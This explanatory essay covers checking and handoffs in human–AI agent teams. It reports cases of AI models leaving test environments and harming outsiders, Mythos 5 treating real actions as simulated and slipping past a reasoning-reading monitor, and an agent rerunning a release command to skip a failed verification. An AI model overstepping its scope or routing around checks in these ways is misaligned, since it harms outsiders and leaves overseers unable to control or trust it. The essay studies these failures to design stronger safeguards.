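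The evidence best supports both explanations, to different degrees in each incident. The Opus 4.6 case was mainly due to faulty equipment, since the model tried to leave and could not. The Mythos 5 case was mainly due to the model. Either a closed network or a model that stayed within its task would have prevented the harm, so the tests effectively had two safeguards. But these were not independent, because the same unverified statement, "you have no internet access", gave Anthropic a reason not to watch for internet traffic and the models a reason to dismiss the traffic they saw.

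### Outside investigations

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period in question and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR appears not to have published its findings by early November. Its 5 November report is about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation.

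An earlier METR review shows why the terms of such reviews matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only the developer's report can test its arguments but not the facts behind them. METR (2026) has also scanned its own evaluations and reported no evidence so far of agents hacking outsiders.

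The problem also involved other developers' models. Irregular says the duplicated name affected "a few of our customers" but does not name them. Anthropic noticed that someone had been inside the company's system before Opus 4.7, and suspects that other AI agents left the traces. Kumari mentions a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark, but the similarity alone does not show that Irregular built that test. If models from several companies made the same mistake in one environment, that would strengthen the evidence that the environment was at fault. The models could still be at fault too, because similar training may have given them the same weakness.

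XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If the models behave well only because they can tell they are being tested, the improvement may not hold outside the laboratory.

### New requirements for testing partners

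Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations after the incidents. It has resumed them under a set of practices that apply to every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic follows the same practices.

By default, a test must run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Partners should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to stray outside the exercise. This check addresses the targets that were not working in two of the incidents, provided that somebody also notices if a target stops working partway through a test.

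Every prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope and which are not. It must phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim gave the model no guidance once it turned out to be false, whereas the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

In July Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later simulations give less reason for confidence. Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs of an exercise that stated its scope but could only be solved by going outside it. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary tests is probably lower. Even so, a written limit needs to be backed by a control that works whether or not the model complies.

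Partners must therefore run a live monitor that is given the scope of the exercise, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes beyond that scope. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the old transcripts, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. An existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning, which treated everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about half.

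The monitor had received the model's excuse along with the evidence, much as a second nurse hears the first nurse's answer before working out the dose herself. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not fully solve the problem. In the internal research model's run, the same monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was doing, and the actions alone did not trigger an alert. A monitor could judge the actions first, then read the reasoning, and alert a person if either raised concern.

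Irregular has promised to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, and it has formed an internal team to challenge its own beliefs about containment. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If both companies test the network separately, they will sometimes duplicate work, but that does less harm than another break-in. Anthropic's list assigns partners to confirm that a task is solvable and evaluators to run the monitor, but it does not assign anyone to check the isolated environment, whose configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins".

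## Which protocols carry over to teams of people and AI agents

"Should be verified" names no verifier. OSHA's power-line rule has a similar gap, which a crew can close by putting a name beside the test. The case for using the same remedy with AI agents rests on three premises:

1. Handoffs fail when nobody owns a check.
2. Protocols work because they name a checker, the evidence that counts and a default for when nobody can check.
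3. An AI agent can be that checker, or can help the person who is.

If all three hold, handoff protocols should work in teams that include agents, but these teams vary widely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, which differ in who leads, how much members depend on one another and how they communicate. In one study they cite, a person and an AI used facial recognition to control entry to a building; in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type of team hold for another. Most of the evidence on agents comes from teams that write software or answer test questions, so it is less informative about a control room or a hospital ward.

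### Do agents leave checks to one another?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven agent frameworks, which are software for building AI agents on large language models (LLMs) and connecting them into teams. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, three of which concern verification.

| Failure | Share of all failures |
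|---|---|
| The agents ended the task too early | 6.2% |
| No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

These add up to 23.5%, so most failures began elsewhere. Incorrect checks were also slightly more common than missing ones, and naming a checker does little to prevent incorrect checks. However, the shares probably understate the value of checking, because a good final check would also catch many failures that began earlier. Cemri and colleagues got better results when they added verification. The models they tested are now old, and a language model assigned most of the labels.

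*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion of responsibility more directly by comparing a single agent with a team of copies of the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

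When a team of Mythos Preview agents wrote the program, the share of sepsis cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent wrote it. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five Claude models tested. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points or less for the two weaker models. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on patient records and discover that it was sending sick people home. Teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it.

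Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This analysis cannot prove that the missing tests caused the harm, because the researchers did not assign the tests at random. The model that read the transcripts for signs of diffusion also had access to each run's outcome.

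Srinivasan and colleagues define diffusion by what agents do, so their finding does not depend on a model feeling any duty. Diffusion may have a simpler cause in AI agents than in people. Darley and Latané's participants had no assigned job when the seizure began, whereas each AI coder had a module to write, and developers train models to stay within their instructions. A coder that ignores a fault in another coder's module may be doing what its developer wanted, but nobody has then tested the program as a whole.

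The researchers then tried several ways of assigning the missing check. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap. Making the manager responsible and requiring coders to report concerns to it did not either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points on average, though it worked unevenly on two of the models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement and raised the score by 32 points. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own modules, but it did not make them test more often.

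This is good evidence that naming a checker can help agents as well as people, but the results varied by task and model. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and missing tests consistently explained the gap for only one model. The combined arrangement was again the most reliable, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers, and other developers' models may respond differently.

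### Loafing, conformity and redundancy

Two other studies borrow terms from social psychology for results that may have little to do with responsibility. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested each model alone, showing it a simulated consensus of other models in favour of a wrong answer. With two simulated peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of tasks and from 98% to 9% on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got worse, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not follow the false consensus at any group size.

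In one of these settings, the model's reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but its final answer was right only 23% of the time. So the model often did the work and then discarded the result, which looks more like conformity than leaving the work to someone else. Shehata and Li treat the two pressures as inseparable in their set-up. Researchers could try to separate them by telling a model that other agents are available to check but have not answered yet.

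The Ringelmann effect is the decline in each person's contribution as a group grows, as when people pull on a rope together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a much steeper decline when language models debate, but it calls this a structural analogy and does not claim that the models loaf. Correlations between the models' answers were 0.56 to 0.85, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in published data on human groups. If ten agents produce the same answer, nine of them add nothing, however much work each one does. Assigning responsibility cannot fix that, so a developer needs to know whether a team's members are loafing or duplicating each other's answers before choosing a remedy.

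### What a software handoff passes on

Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) explains how one widely available framework transfers a task. The developer lists the agents and the permitted routes between them. The framework gives each agent a tool for each route, with a short description of when to use it, such as "Suspected return fraud or abuse". When an agent uses the tool, control moves to the next agent, which can see the whole conversation so far.

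This protects control better than a spoken handoff between pilots, because the framework always tracks which agent is active. It also enforces the permitted routes. But an agent can receive a task without first accepting a duty to check anything. A developer who wants a refund verified before it goes out has to write that into an agent's instructions or add a fixed pause for a person to review the work. In the Python version, if the developer declares no routes, any agent can hand off to any other, so nobody has decided where a task should end up.

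Passing on the whole conversation avoids gaps in the log, but it also passes on every unsupported claim. An agent that reads "I have confirmed these files are unused" is like a nurse who hears her colleague's dose before calculating her own. The agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied shared only messages and files, not reasoning or chat history, so a coder agent had little information beyond what the manager agent passed on. Air traffic controllers address both problems by having the incoming controller look at the traffic before hearing the briefing. A developer could copy that order by giving the second agent the raw evidence first and the conversation afterwards.

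A handoff can also make an agent's own idea look like a person's order. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands on a developer's computer. A main agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent, which receives the instruction where a user's request would normally appear. If the main agent has decided by itself to delete something, the deletion looks fully authorised to the subagent.

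Anthropic therefore has a separate model, called a classifier, examine the task before the main agent delegates it, while the user's words are still available for comparison. The classifier examines the subagent's actions again when the results come back. It can block the delegation, but on the return it only adds a warning. Even a sound check at every handoff can miss harm that arises from how the parts interact. For this reason, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, which fits the result with the sepsis program.

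### Readback

A word-for-word readback from an agent would catch few errors, because text reaches the agent intact. An agent can also repeat an instruction perfectly and still not follow it. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up 13.2% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified, more than any one of the three types of verification failure. Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder about scope within a few steps of receiving it.

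An agent's readback is more useful if it lists what the agent is about to do, such as the 212 files it will delete, because a person can compare the list with what she knows. "I will delete only unused files" merely repeats the instruction. There is some evidence that people read agents' plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests to run a single command. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but they are evidently not approving them by habit.

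The software that runs an agent has to check each action against the approved plan and block any that is not in it, because approval alone does not make the agent keep to the plan.

### Conditional instructions

An agent can receive an instruction with all five parts and still carry on when the condition is not met. In one example from Anthropic's account of auto mode, adapted from the company's internal incident log, an agent's command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped verification.

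A developer can place the gate outside the software agent, just as a stop bar is outside the cockpit. If the agent's account has no permission to delete files until a record of the check exists, the agent can't delete them by ignoring the condition. But the gate has to depend on the condition itself. The stop bar at Dubai ran on a timer instead. Similarly, an agent that can write "checked" in the record that opens the gate can open it without doing the check.

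Contingency instructions, such as "If anything goes wrong, stop and report", are weaker for agents because many agent failures show no sign that anything is wrong. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures produced a plausible but unusable response and no error message, so that instruction would not have stopped those runs.

The sepsis experiment fits this pattern. The coders who shared responsibility had to fix any safety problem they observed, and those who answered to the manager had to report any concern that arose. Both instructions applied only once a coder noticed something wrong, so an agent that never ran the whole program could follow them without doing anything. The safety lead had to ensure that the finished system met its goal, which requires looking for problems. The lead may therefore have done better partly because of what it was told to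 do, and not only because one agent held the responsibility. An experiment could separate these explanations by ordering all eight coders to run the full program before finishing.

### A second model as checker

A second model added to check the first may miss the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

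The pattern persists in much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

This can be compared with Swain and Guttmann's levels of dependence. If two checkers each miss a share N of cases and their errors have correlation ρ, the second misses N + ρ(1 − N) of the cases that the first missed. "High" dependence is the same formula with ρ = 0.5. With N = 8% and ρ = 0.56, the second model misses about 60% of the first one's errors, so both are wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if the models were independent. A second model is still useful because it would flag about two in five of the first one's errors, but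 agreement among three such models is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Using a less capable model reduces the dependence but adds errors. Errors by leading models and by small, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. They would therefore dispute roughly a third of the leading models' correct decisions, and someone would have to settle those disputes. The majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven judges was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. Using a different kind of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge.

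These studies concern preferences, grades and test questions, and models might share fewer errors when they search for hazards. The sepsis experiment is closer to a hazard search, and in it, review by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A check that does not rely on a model's judgement, such as running the program on known cases or reading an access log, is more likely to catch problems that both models overlook.

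### Speaking up and asking

AI agents may defer to a superior even though they have no career to lose by disagreeing. In one forecasting exercise in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but Shehata and Li found deference in thousands of trials. They also found an effect something like that of rank. In one comparison, swapping the order of two simulated peers raised accuracy from 37% to 61%, because the first name listed had more influence when it belonged to a high-authority model.

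Opening a channel for concerns is not enough. A group chat partly helped the two most capable models in the sepsis task and was unreliable in the recommender task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving disagreement and adding human review where the stakes are high. A developer could do this by collecting each agent's answer before any agent sees the others', and by sending a person the dissenting answer along with the majority's. The software could also block the next step until an objection gets a reply, which would remove the need for the persistence that graded assertion requires of a first officer.

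Asking for clarification is a way of speaking up before a mistake. Failing to ask accounted for 6.8% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. Agents tend to guess where a colleague might ask. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Like any contingency, a rule that an agent must ask whenever something is unclear works only if the agent notices that it applies, and an agent that has found a plausible match may not. Specifying the cases in advance is safer, for example by requiring the agent to ask whenever the user has not named the exact item to delete.

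### Authority to stop

In the final step of graded assertion, a first officer takes the controls. The classifier in Claude Code has narrower authority. It can block an action, and Claude then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns the decisions to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run, like the car that stops when its driver does not respond.

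An agent should also be able to stop itself, as the replays of the 2026 incidents suggested. But its operators need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation, and they need to use it in time. A person can halt a 30-hour run that has gone wrong, but a two-second deletion is over before anyone can react, so quick and irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

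### People approving agents' actions

The obvious place for that check is a prompt that asks a person to approve each command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Testing how carefully people look requires planting a command they should refuse.

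In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Parasuraman and Manzey's loop predicts this decline.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. If every command had gone to both, they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The human check added so little mainly because people caught so few dangerous commands, so presenting the prompts better might help more than adding a second approver.

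Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make the classifier the default, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so real users may be more careful. Results were less favourable in an earlier test, where the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at the company. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

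Claude Code lets the agent edit files within a project without a check by the classifier, because people can review the changes later. That is reasonable if somebody does review them, but a reviewer who knows that a classifier is running may think it has already checked the code. Reviewers may also have less time, since Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If the hours for review stay the same, each pull request gets 20% less time. The experiment with planted commands does not show how many defects reviewers miss in such code, but a company could find out by planting known defects in changes that cannot reach its customers.

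### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may achieve little by itself, since training about the bias had no measurable effect on the pilots Mosier and Skitka studied. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

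Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which could exempt some of the most important users.

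The word "separately" matters because two people who see the same proposed match and score are likely to make the same mistake. The Act's introductory text suggests that automatically logging each verification could be enough, but such a log would show two confirmations even if the second person had copied the first. The Australian nurses also met a two-person rule on paper. To make the rule work as intended, an organisation could hide the first person's decision from the second and sometimes include a match it knows to be false.

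These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 does not cover most coding agents, but it would cover one that served as a safety component in running an electricity network.

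### Deleting unused data

In an invented example, an engineer at a utility wants to free some storage. He assures an AI agent that the old meter exports are unused and tells it to delete them. The agent finds a folder called "exports_old" whose contents haven't changed in 14 months, and asks for permission to delete it. The engineer approves, as he has approved forty other requests that day. One file in the folder is the only copy of the readings that the billing department uses each January to correct customers' accounts.

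The engineer thought the agent would check for anything still in use, but the agent's instructions stated that nothing was. The storage team could have seen the billing program in its access logs, but it expected engineers to know their own data. Each had some reason to leave the check to one of the others. The approval prompt did not help, because the engineer was only confirming what he already believed.

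The same request as a five-part conditional instruction names Maya, who manages the billing data, as the checker.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Condition | No person or program has read the file in the past 400 days, and no rule requires the company to keep it |
| Who verifies | Maya |
| Evidence | The storage system's own access log, and the company's list of records it must keep |
| Action | Move the files that Maya has approved to a locked folder, and delete them after 60 days |
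| Default | If the log is incomplete or Maya has not replied, keep the file |

The log covers 400 days because some programs run only once a year. A 90-day log would show a yearly program only about a quarter of the time. Moving the files before deleting them leaves time to undo a mistake. If the deletion date falls after January, the billing program will fail to find its file while someone can still restore it. The default uses a little storage.

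The agent still does most of the work. It can search the company's code for references to each file, compile the list and attach the log entries. The storage system should deny the agent's account permission to delete anything until Maya has approved the list. Just before the deletion, the storage system should check the log again, because someone may have started using one of the files since Maya checked.

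Maya could approve the list without reading it, as most of the paid testers did with the dangerous command. To make this less likely, the form could show her a few doubtful files at a time instead of several hundred names, and ask which program last read each one, which she can learn only from the log. The company could also add a file it knows is in use, with the deletion disabled, to see whether she catches it. If the agent passes the job to a subagent, it should hand over the signed list itself. If it only said "Maya has approved the deletion", the subagent would have another assurance but no way to tell which files she had seen.
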